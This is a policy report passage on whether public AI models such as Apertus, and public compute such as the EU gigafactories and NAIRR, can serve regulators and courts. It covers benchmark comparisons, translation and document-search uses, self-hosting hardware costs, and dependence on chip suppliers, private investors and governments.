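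Frontier models are also improving faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the figure is little evidence of progress in translation or legal research, and improvement on tests of the models' abilities has not sped up as much. Even so, a public model updated once a year could easily fall further behind.

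For simpler work, the ratio can overstate the gap. Once a model translates a residence permit correctly, more compute doesn't improve the translation. About 40 percent of Apertus's training data is also in languages other than English, which does little to raise its scores on English programming tests but helps an office that receives documents in Romansh.

### Scores against models of similar size

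The most detailed comparison is for Apertus 1.0. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the 70B model against two open-weight models of about the same size, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| DROP | Finding and combining facts in a passage | 50.8 | 72.0 | 64.4 |
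| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| SwitzerlandQA | Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| HellaSwag, multilingual | Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Apertus did only slightly better, and it trailed both rivals even on questions about Switzerland.

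OLMo-2 32B, which is also fully open and less than half the size of Apertus, averaged 75.1 on reasoning and following instructions, against 61.8 for Apertus, so openness does not fully explain Apertus's lower score. OLMo-2's developers concentrated on English, so part of the difference comes from Apertus covering 1,811 languages.

Apertus 1.5 is better than the previous version on nearly every test, according to Xu and colleagues. The 8B model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including the open-weight ones, and thinking mode raises its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The 70B model's score for calling outside software rose from 58.0 to 70.1, which is within 1.5 points of Llama 3.3, a model Meta released in December 2024, 19 months earlier. Xu and colleagues also report that Apertus 1.5 still invents facts in short answers.

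Federico Magnolfi, of the Swiss company Artificialy, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 of Apertus trailed the leading American models by about two years at its release, which he considered a very long time in this field. He gave no method for his estimate, but Artificialy sells services that use Apertus, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

### A test on real questions in Zurich

The digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich, in one version with Apertus and another with an OpenAI model. Both versions use retrieval, a method that would also suit a regulator searching a company's documents:

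1. Software cuts the documents into short passages.
2. A small "embedding" model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the software finds the passages with the closest numbers.
4. A second small model ranks those passages by relevance.
5. The language model writes an answer from the best ones.

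Liip's software scores each answer from 1 to 6 and counts anything above 3 as good. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026), the share of good answers to real users rose from 40 percent with Apertus 1.0 to 59 percent with version 1.5. The commercial version, which runs on OpenAI's models, improved from 70 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 87 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI designed to be cheap. Apertus gained slightly more but remained well behind Luna.

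Liip also asked both systems the same 20 questions on one day. Luna won six, Apertus 1.5 won two, and they tied on 12. Apertus 1.5 was more likely than version 1.0 to indicate when it couldn't answer. Version 1.0 had named a former mayor as the current one, while version 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain the name. Liip's software scores such a reply lower, but an investigator would much prefer it to a wrong name.

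Faithfulness, which measures how closely an answer sticks to the retrieved sources, is the most important result for overseers. On real traffic, Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84. On 25 users' questions that Liip ran through both systems, its scoring software rated average quality almost equal, at 4.92 for Apertus and 5.08 for Luna, but faithfulness was 0.59 and 0.83. Apertus's answers contained more that the sources did not support, and a regulator who relied on such an answer to accuse a company could lose the case.

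The comparison is not entirely fair to Apertus. Liip gave it half as much source text per question because Apertus costs roughly four times as much per token. Liip also paired it with a different embedding model, which ranked population reports from 2010 to 2013 above current pages. The embedding model probably also explains why Apertus scored 6 when asked the city's age in German and 2 when asked in English. Liip thinks the faithfulness gap depends as much on this surrounding software as on Apertus. But an overseer that hosts its own system has to supply that software, so a good language model would not be enough.

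### Translation

Public models are most clearly good enough for translation. The Swiss canton of Ticino handles sensitive papers in Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Its staff may use online tools such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first.

EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy built the replacement by fine-tuning the 8B version of Apertus on translation data, finishing with manually translated examples and human feedback. The canton installed the model on GPUs in its own data centre. The fine-tuned model scored 94 percent on Artificialy's test, up from 90 percent before fine-tuning. It beat Meta's Llama Scout, which scored 91.4 percent, and the unmodified 70B version of Apertus, which scored 92 percent and took about nine times as much compute to train as the 8B version.

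The seller ran that test, and the canton planned to try the tool with about 100 employees before offering it more widely. But Swissinfo reports that Ticino has since decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and that the migration office benefits most. A regulator that receives confidential complaints in several languages has much the same need, though it should still have a human translator check any passage that a decision depends on.

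### Searching documents

A public model can help an investigator find documents, provided that somebody then reads them. The embedding model does most of the searching, and Liip's is a small open-weight model that would run on a single GPU. If the language model misdescribes a contract, the investigator will notice when reading it. The greater danger is that the search misses a relevant document, which a better language model at the last step would not fix.

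Summarising a large file is harder. Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens at once, or roughly 200,000 English words. The federal comments that Claude Fable 5 analysed for Ho and Martin came to more than 500,000 words, so Apertus would have to process them in at least three parts and combine the results. Its summaries are not yet reliably faithful to their sources, so staff would need to check every sentence, which removes much of the benefit.

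New Jersey's courts built an internal system that lets judges and staff upload documents and ask questions about them. It had 11 users in an early 2025 pilot and now has more than 2,000, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, which shows strong demand for this kind of tool. Judge Michael Blee, who directs the courts' administration, said the system runs on "a public LLM engine" inside the judiciary's own protected infrastructure. He did not name the model, and "public" probably means that anyone can obtain it. The case shows that a court can offer AI within its own infrastructure, but it is not evidence that a publicly owned model would satisfy judges.

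### Legal research

Open-ended legal research is still too hard for Apertus to do reliably. This research requires a model to plan a search, open sources, notice what is missing and search again. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. According to its model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model also cannot use tools in thinking mode, so a court would have to choose between its better reasoning and its ability to search.

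Stronger models also make mistakes. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation in which leading commercial legal research products invented material 17 to 33 percent of the time. When they included a made-up account of a Supreme Court ruling in a question to a newer model, its answer treated the account as true and built an argument on it. A judge has to check citations from any model.

Good software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Stanford's RegLab built a research assistant called STARA that represents each legal provision along with its definitions and cross-references. Ho and Martin had it list federal officials whom the president can remove only for cause, as Justice Stephen Breyer had done in a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent. In less than an hour, STARA found 93 percent of Breyer's entries and at least eight plausible ones that he had missed. A court could test whether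 a public model inside such software comes close to that result. Checking one provision at a time is much easier for a model than planning the whole search.

South Korea's Supreme Court has also chosen a narrow task, sentencing, for the model it is developing. The project costs more than $7 million. At $2 per GPU hour, the main training run of Apertus 70B would have cost about $12 million, so the court is probably adapting an existing model or training a small one. Ho and Martin give no test results, so the project does not yet show that a court-owned model works.

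### Company filings

A public model can handle the most repetitive of the many kinds of company documents that regulators read. For example, an agency that receives thousands of incident reports in a standard format might want to extract the date, the product and the type of harm from each. It could fine-tune the 8B model on a few thousand reports that staff had already labelled, then measure its errors on other labelled reports. Ticino's experience suggests that this could work well.

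Public models may be less reliable for checking long safety reports. The system card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and a regulator might want to know whether a claim in one chapter conflicts with a test result in another. DROP is the closest of the tests above to this task because it requires models to find and combine facts. Apertus 1.0 got only half of it right, on passages far shorter than a system card.

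Better open-weight models also make many mistakes with professional documents. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral's Large 4 scored 67 percent in preliminary results on FinWorkBench, a finance test, about the same as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral's Medium 3.5 scored 37 percent. A regulator could use the stronger models to suggest where to look, but an error rate of one in three is too high to rely on them for a finding.

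### Testing another model

Evaluators use AI to write test questions, play the part of a user, and grade thousands of answers. A self-hosted model keeps the questions secret, so a company can't see them in advance and train its model to pass.

Apertus is probably good enough for the simplest grading, such as deciding whether a chatbot refused a request, if staff check a sample by hand. For harder grading, even the Apertus team relied on Alibaba's Qwen, and Dhoot used Google's Gemini to study OLMo. A grader much weaker than the model under test may miss a subtle flaw in its code or accept a clever excuse. Public models are therefore poorly suited to judging the most capable agents, which evaluation institutes most want to examine.

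Low test scores matter much less in experiments on how training shapes a model. Prelude could be very useful for such experiments, although OpenEuroLLM warns against using it for high-stakes decisions and says its fluency "should not be mistaken for accuracy".

### The machines needed for self-hosting

An overseer running Apertus 70B needs enough GPU memory for the weights and the text being processed. swiss-ai lists the current version at 72 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes (GB), more than the 80 GB an H100 chip holds.

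While the model works, it also stores two sets of numbers for every token of the conversation so that it does not have to recalculate them. Apertus 70B has 80 layers, each with eight groups of 128 numbers per set. The memory for one token is therefore:

2 sets × 80 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

Each token of text takes up about a third of a megabyte of memory. A single conversation at the full length of 262,144 tokens would need another 86 GB, for a total of 230 GB. Three H100s could barely hold that, and the model's layers do not divide evenly among three chips, so the practical minimum is four. The developers' recommended settings also divide the model among four GPUs and let it use 80 percent of their memory. On H100s, that would leave about 112 GB for text, enough for one very long document or around 40 conversations of 8,000 tokens each.

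A smaller budget would still be enough for many offices. Storing each weight in half a byte usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it shrinks the 70B model to 36 GB, which fits on one H100. The 8B model needs about 18 GB even at full precision.

Running four GPUs all year uses about 35,000 GPU hours, which would cost $70,000 to $105,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Buying them at the EU gigafactories' planned cost per chip, which includes the building and supporting equipment, would cost about €170,000. A national regulator could afford either. Staff would probably cost more, since Stanford needs one or two full-time engineers for a service that doesn't run its own models.

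Small courts would have more trouble. Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Law360 that the 94 US federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". If each bought four GPUs, most of the GPUs would sit idle for much of the day. One shared service for all the districts would be cheaper and easier to secure.

### A stronger commercial model on the same terms

An overseer with its own machines can run any open-weight model on them. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are much more capable than Apertus. An overseer that hosts one of them controls how it runs as much as it would with a self-hosted public model. This is the main challenge to the case for a public model as a tool.

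The larger models need more hardware. Large 4 has a trillion weights, which would fill 25 H100s at two bytes each. At one byte each, they would fit on two standard servers with eight H100s apiece, and at half a byte, on one. But the model uses only 49 billion weights per token, fewer than Apertus 70B does, so it needs less arithmetic to generate each token. A regulator with a few hundred thousand euros to spend could run it.

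Mistral's example also suggests that public laboratories lack more than computing time. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in two months on about 4,000 GPUs, according to Stanciuc. That is about 5.8 million GPU hours, slightly less than the main run of Apertus 70B. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Mistral had newer and faster chips and its reinforcement learning was still under way. But a better design, fewer restrictions on data and more experienced staff probably explain much of the difference between the models. EUROPA, the planned European model with more than 400 billion weights, will show whether a publicly backed project can narrow that gap.

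An overseer cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. It could not tell whether Mistral's Large 4 had learned from one party's documents, whether it scored well on a test because it had seen the questions, or which sample answers taught it to treat one kind of complaint as more serious than another. It also could not search the data for text planted to change the model's behaviour. It would also be awkward for a European regulator to use Mistral's model to read Mistral's own filings, although the regulator could use another company's model for that case.

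Knowing how a model was made matters less when a person can check its results without that knowledge. An investigator can compare a summary with the original contract, and a programmer can run a test that the model wrote. For such work, a stronger commercial model is usually the better choice. When the result is a judgement, such as a ranking of complaints by seriousness, there may be nothing to compare it with. This strengthens the case for a model with published data, although publishing the data does not make the model's judgement right.

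Ticino's translation tool, supplied by Artificialy, previously ran on Mixtral, a commercial open-weight model whose developer, Mistral, has not released the full training data. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, told EPFL that Apertus's open data and ethical standards were an important reason for switching to it. Luca Gambardella, Artificialy's chief executive, said that his company had also made good test results a condition of using Apertus. The canton could have both good quality and open training data for translation, but an agency that wanted to analyse a company's source code would, for now, have to give up either some quality or its knowledge of the training data.

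## Whether public ownership brings independence

Whether public ownership makes an overseer independent depends on whom it needs to be independent of. Frontier developers could refuse access, change a model or read the overseer's questions. A chip designer, a cloud company or the government that controls their exports can stop a public computing centre from growing or even from running. Ticino's officials, for example, can find out what data Apertus was trained on, but they still depend on foreign companies for the chips that run it and on Swiss institutions for the next version. Regulators and courts often have to judge their own government, which may be paying for the machines they use.

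A state can gain one kind of independence and lose another. If it wants to free its regulators from relying on OpenAI, it will probably buy Nvidia's chips, and will then depend on Nvidia to keep supplying them and on the US government to keep allowing their export. If it brings in private investors so that the project can survive a budget cut, the investors will want something in return. If it pays for everything itself, the project will depend on the next finance minister continuing to fund it.

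### Chips, cloud services and donated credits

NAIRR's donors include companies that its researchers might want to study, such as OpenAI. If these companies withdrew, researchers would lose free access to their closed models and cloud services, probably as soon as the current awards ended. The machines at universities and Energy Department laboratories would keep running, so work on open-weight models could continue on a smaller scale. Export controls are a minor worry for an American programme, since the United States issues the most important controls on AI chips.

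The Apertus team trained its model on the Alps supercomputer, which does not run on donated credits. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Alps with Nvidia's GPUs, and the US government can restrict both companies' exports. Switzerland came close to such a restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule letting 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capping sales to most other countries. Switzerland was not among the 18, and neither were Luxembourg and Poland, two of the countries that have since founded the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, days before companies had to comply.

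EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, has machines with GPUs from two designers. Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 use Nvidia's, while LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD's. This gives European researchers some protection against a decision by one company, although moving software from Nvidia's chips to AMD's takes work. It does not protect them against the US government, because both companies are American, or against a disruption in Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips for both.

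Regulation 2026/150, published on EUR-Lex, requires EuroHPC to use a European supply chain as far as possible and to use the best components. These aims currently conflict for AI chips. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the Commission hopes that large, predictable orders from its planned gigafactories will encourage European companies to design processors and eventually make them. Even if they do, the first sites will open with foreign chips.

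The effect of a withdrawal depends on what the supplier provides. A company can end access to a closed model within hours, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and access to a rented cloud machine could end almost as quickly. Chips that a public body owns keep working after an embargo, but the computing centre would lose spare parts, repairs and perhaps software updates, and it could not expand. If 5 percent of Alps's 10,752 GPUs failed every year and nobody could replace them, about 8,300 would still work after five years, twice as many as the Apertus team used at once. Researchers could keep running and studying existing models, but they would have little chance of keeping up with the most advanced ones.

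An overseer can therefore tolerate dependence on chip suppliers better than a laboratory that wants to build leading models. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) defines sovereignty as resilience, the ability to keep critical capabilities going under stress, and describes complete self-sufficiency as neither realistic nor desirable. For sectors such as health care, it suggests keeping the computers in the EU under European operators, even if the parts come from abroad. This is a sensible standard for overseers too. A regulator with four GPUs of its own and a couple of spares could finish its current investigations during an embargo.

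Much of Europe is far from that standard. Tarkowski and Sieker cite an estimate that Europe spends €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, with 83 percent of it going to American providers.

### What private investors get from the gigafactories

The EU's planned gigafactories will be public mainly in the sense that public bodies will be customers. Under the regulation, the EU could either pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment and own that share for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the call for bids uses the second option. The public money is an advance order for computing time rather than a grant, and it does not give the EU ownership of the chips.

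Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. If the EU pays its full 17 percent, public bodies will cover at least 34 percent of the equipment and receive computing time in proportion. This fits the plan for two euros of private investment for every euro of public money. The private partners also pay the running costs. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note from the Council of the European Union, estimates that each site would cost €3–5 billion and gives this as the reason for letting industry lead.

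In return, the consortium of private and other partners runs the site and can sell the capacity that public bodies have not bought. A chip supplier may join, but the contract must then include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Commission and the paying countries sit on a governance body for each site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the site's ownership or strategic purpose, moves critical assets out of the EU, or makes an access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten EU interests. The list of decisions that need approval does not include prices or the choice of ordinary customers.

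Some of those customers may be companies that regulators want to check. Open Future found that the tender lets "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, act as anchor customers, especially in the first phase. The services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". The arrangement makes commercial sense because data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google to get a faster return on their investment. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a plan to broaden their customer base.

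The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, had already written to EuroHPC asking it to protect European interests (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). Its *EAIF newsletter* warns that public investment could create new dependence on foreign hyperscalers. The Forum's members would like the business themselves, but the tender does permit such dependence.

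For an overseer, sharing a building with Google is a smaller problem than needing Google's permission to use a model. But the operator would depend on Google for its income, and if machines were scarce, it might serve its largest customer first and leave a regulator waiting. The contracts must set a quality of service for public users, and every year the operator must submit an audit and data on the use of the EU's computing time, so serious neglect would probably be discovered.

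The European Parliament proposed stricter rules than those adopted, which would have barred companies from non-participating countries unless the Commission made an exception, and reserved computing time for EU-funded research, small companies and bodies that practise open science. The final law restricts or excludes outside companies only where their participation would harm EU interests, and reserves time only for EU-funded research and innovation. But it also makes the EU's share of the time free for public-law bodies, which should include most regulators and courts.

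Warso argues in *Private investors are steering Europe's AI race* that companies and officials increasingly exercise power over AI through investment decisions and partnerships, so people who watch only new legislation will miss much of it. Open Future, where Warso is director of research, also wants fewer exemptions for commercial confidentiality in public-private funds, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*

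### What EFAI's partners might want

EFAI's private partners are supplying most of its initial cash, but their share of the project would fall below half if computing time were counted. Participating countries plan to provide computing time worth about $1 billion over five years, at $2 per GPU hour. The laboratory would therefore lose most of its cash for salaries if the partners left, and most of its computers if the countries did.

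The partners that the Élysée named, AMD and Schwarz Digits, are suppliers rather than frontier developers. AMD would benefit if European researchers wrote software for its chips, and Schwarz Digits sells cloud services. Neither interest is an obvious reason to obstruct research on ChatGPT's flaws. AMD is not completely neutral, however, because in October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10 percent of its shares as part of a deal to supply OpenAI with chips.

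The member states' majority of the votes limits what the partners can impose, but it does not settle who owns patents, who sees results first or whether a partner can delay a model's release. Overseers should want EFAI's statutes to cover these points. They should also ask what happens to successful projects. The earlier plan for a European frontier laboratory, with CFG's support, was to hand them over once "private capital can take over". A regulator that had come to rely on one of those models could then become a private company's customer again.

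### Budgets and political direction

Much of the headline public funding for the gigafactories is still uncertain. Apart from about €1 billion already committed, the EU's share depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU also expects most of the public money to come from the next budget (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

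ITPro reports that the EU can give each of the four smaller sites up to €100 million in the first phase and each of the three larger ones up to €200 million, with four times as much available in the second phase. At first, a smaller site needs only about 25,000 chips, the Council's figure for Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, and a larger site needs about twice as many. At full size, the smaller sites would have at least 75,000 chips each and the larger ones at least 100,000. If the later public money never arrived, private investors could still expand the sites, but the public share of computing time would shrink because it follows the public share of the cost.

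The smaller version could be enough for overseers, since one percent of the public share would still provide about 7 million GPU hours a year. Whether anyone reserves that one percent for them matters more to their work than the size of the budget.

The private money may be the weaker part of the gigafactory plan, which also relies on EU purchases or market guarantees. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, an article about a different EU fund, argues that the EU meets its targets when it uses such purchases or guarantees and misses them when it relies on private investors.

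In the United States, political decisions have already affected research that overseers could use. In August 2025, a few months after NSF began terminating grants, President Trump ordered political appointees to review federal grants and specified that peer reviewers' recommendations were only advisory. The order does not cover computing time, but it affects the grants that pay many NAIRR users' staff. NAIRR has also had to adapt to the administration's priorities. Government Executive reports that the AI Action Plan directed it to build more public-private partnerships, which would probably tie it more closely to its corporate donors.

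European governments steer research too. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a French government committee that keeps AI Factory France in line with the national AI strategy. The project's partners include AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. A government that pays for computers can reasonably want a say in how they are used, and there is no evidence that the committee has blocked a project. Still, a researcher who wanted to examine military AI might hesitate to request computing time there.

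### When the state is a party to the case

A court that replaces Claude with a state-run model has arguably exchanged one party's influence for another's. This is a serious objection because governments are constantly in court over taxes, immigration, benefits and crime, while frontier developers appear in only a tiny share of cases. Most judges therefore need independence from the state far more often than from Anthropic.

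Regulators also investigate governments. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data on the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. If the authority had analysed the evidence on a computer run by another ministry, it could have revealed its suspicions to the government it was investigating.

The state's influence need not be deliberate. Suppose Apertus mistranslated a Ukrainian letter for Ticino's migration office, and the office rejected an application because of the error. A court that checked the translation with the same model could easily repeat the mistake. The court would do better to use another developer's model or a human translator.

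A government might also try to set a model's views. In July 2025 a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma" that models should not favour. A public laboratory that depends on government funding would find it much harder to refuse such a demand than a private company, which can decline to sell to the government.

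However, the objection is stronger against a service that a ministry runs than against a model that a university has published. A government can influence a model through its training, by controlling the service that runs it, or by threatening to end that service. If a court runs its own copy of Apertus, the government can influence that copy only through training. Experts for both sides can also inspect the model's training data and charter, which they cannot do with Claude.

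A court can also choose a model to suit the case. It could use a private company's open-weight model when the state is a party, and a public model when an AI company is. If the government and a frontier developer were on opposite sides, a fully open model from another country would probably be the best choice.

### Safeguards from comparable institutions

Treaty status mainly reduces dependence on a single government. Under CERN's founding treaty, no member can close the laboratory or dictate its programme alone. A member can leave, as Spain did from 1969 to 1983, but CERN has enough other contributors to survive. A treaty does not protect CERN from its members acting together. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because its member states had decided to after the invasion of Ukraine.

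None of the projects here has a treaty of its own. EuroHPC comes closest, since it rests on an EU regulation that no single country can repeal. The gigafactory contracts must also give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. EFAI should gain similar protection if the Commission approves its legal form. NAIRR has a weaker legal basis, because the bill to write it into law was still pending in spring 2026.

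Multi-year budgets reduce the government's power to punish a project for an unwelcome finding. EFAI has five years of promised money and computing time, and the gigafactory purchase contracts must last at least as long. NAIRR's Operations Center also has a five-year award, but NSF can reconsider it after two. Even unusually secure funding can still be cut. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank so that it does not need Congress's annual approval, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

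Peer review limits how much ministers and donors can influence which individual projects are chosen. NAIRR uses reviewers, and the gigafactory law requires an open EU-wide competition for projects that want free computing time to develop open frontier models. But reviewers do not decide how much money a programme has, and NSF's terminations show that a government can cancel a project after it has passed review. Peer review also suits researchers better than regulators, who should not have to describe an investigation to a panel whose members may work with the company concerned. Regulators need a reserved share of the machines, like the priority access that Britain promised its AI Security Institute.

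Separating the operator from the regulator protects oversight from the state's interest in the success of its own projects. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. NAIRR largely avoids this conflict because NSF does not regulate AI companies. The EU has separated the roles only partly. EuroHPC is a separate legal body, but the Commission, whose AI Office enforces the AI Act, represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board. The Commission also casts half the votes on who can use the EU's share of gigafactory time. This could help the AI Office get computing time quickly, but it would also let an American company under investigation argue that its regulator was sponsoring its European rivals.

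Publishing every change to a model makes it easier to find interference by a developer or a government, but somebody with authority still has to act on the findings. In a similar case from cryptography, the US standards agency, NIST, approved a method of generating random numbers in 2006 that the National Security Agency had promoted. Because the design was public, two Microsoft researchers could show the following year that it might contain a back door, but NIST withdrew its recommendation only in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM publish saved versions of their models for outsiders to compare, whereas only licence holders could compare versions of GPT-NL.

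The right to copy a model and self-host it helps an overseer most, because the overseer then depends less on both the developer and the government and does not need their continued goodwill. Apertus, OLMo and Prelude all come with this right, but GPT-NL grants it only to users whom TNO accepts. The gigafactory law requires developers who receive the EU's free computing time for open frontier models to make the models "widely available to public authorities across Europe". An official could read that as access to an online service, so the competition rules should explicitly require downloadable weights.

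An overseer that copies a model still depends on chip suppliers, and the copy soon becomes outdated if nobody pays for a successor. An archived copy of Apertus 1.5 could still translate a residence permit in 2031, but it would probably be of little use for analysing the code of OpenAI's products at that time.
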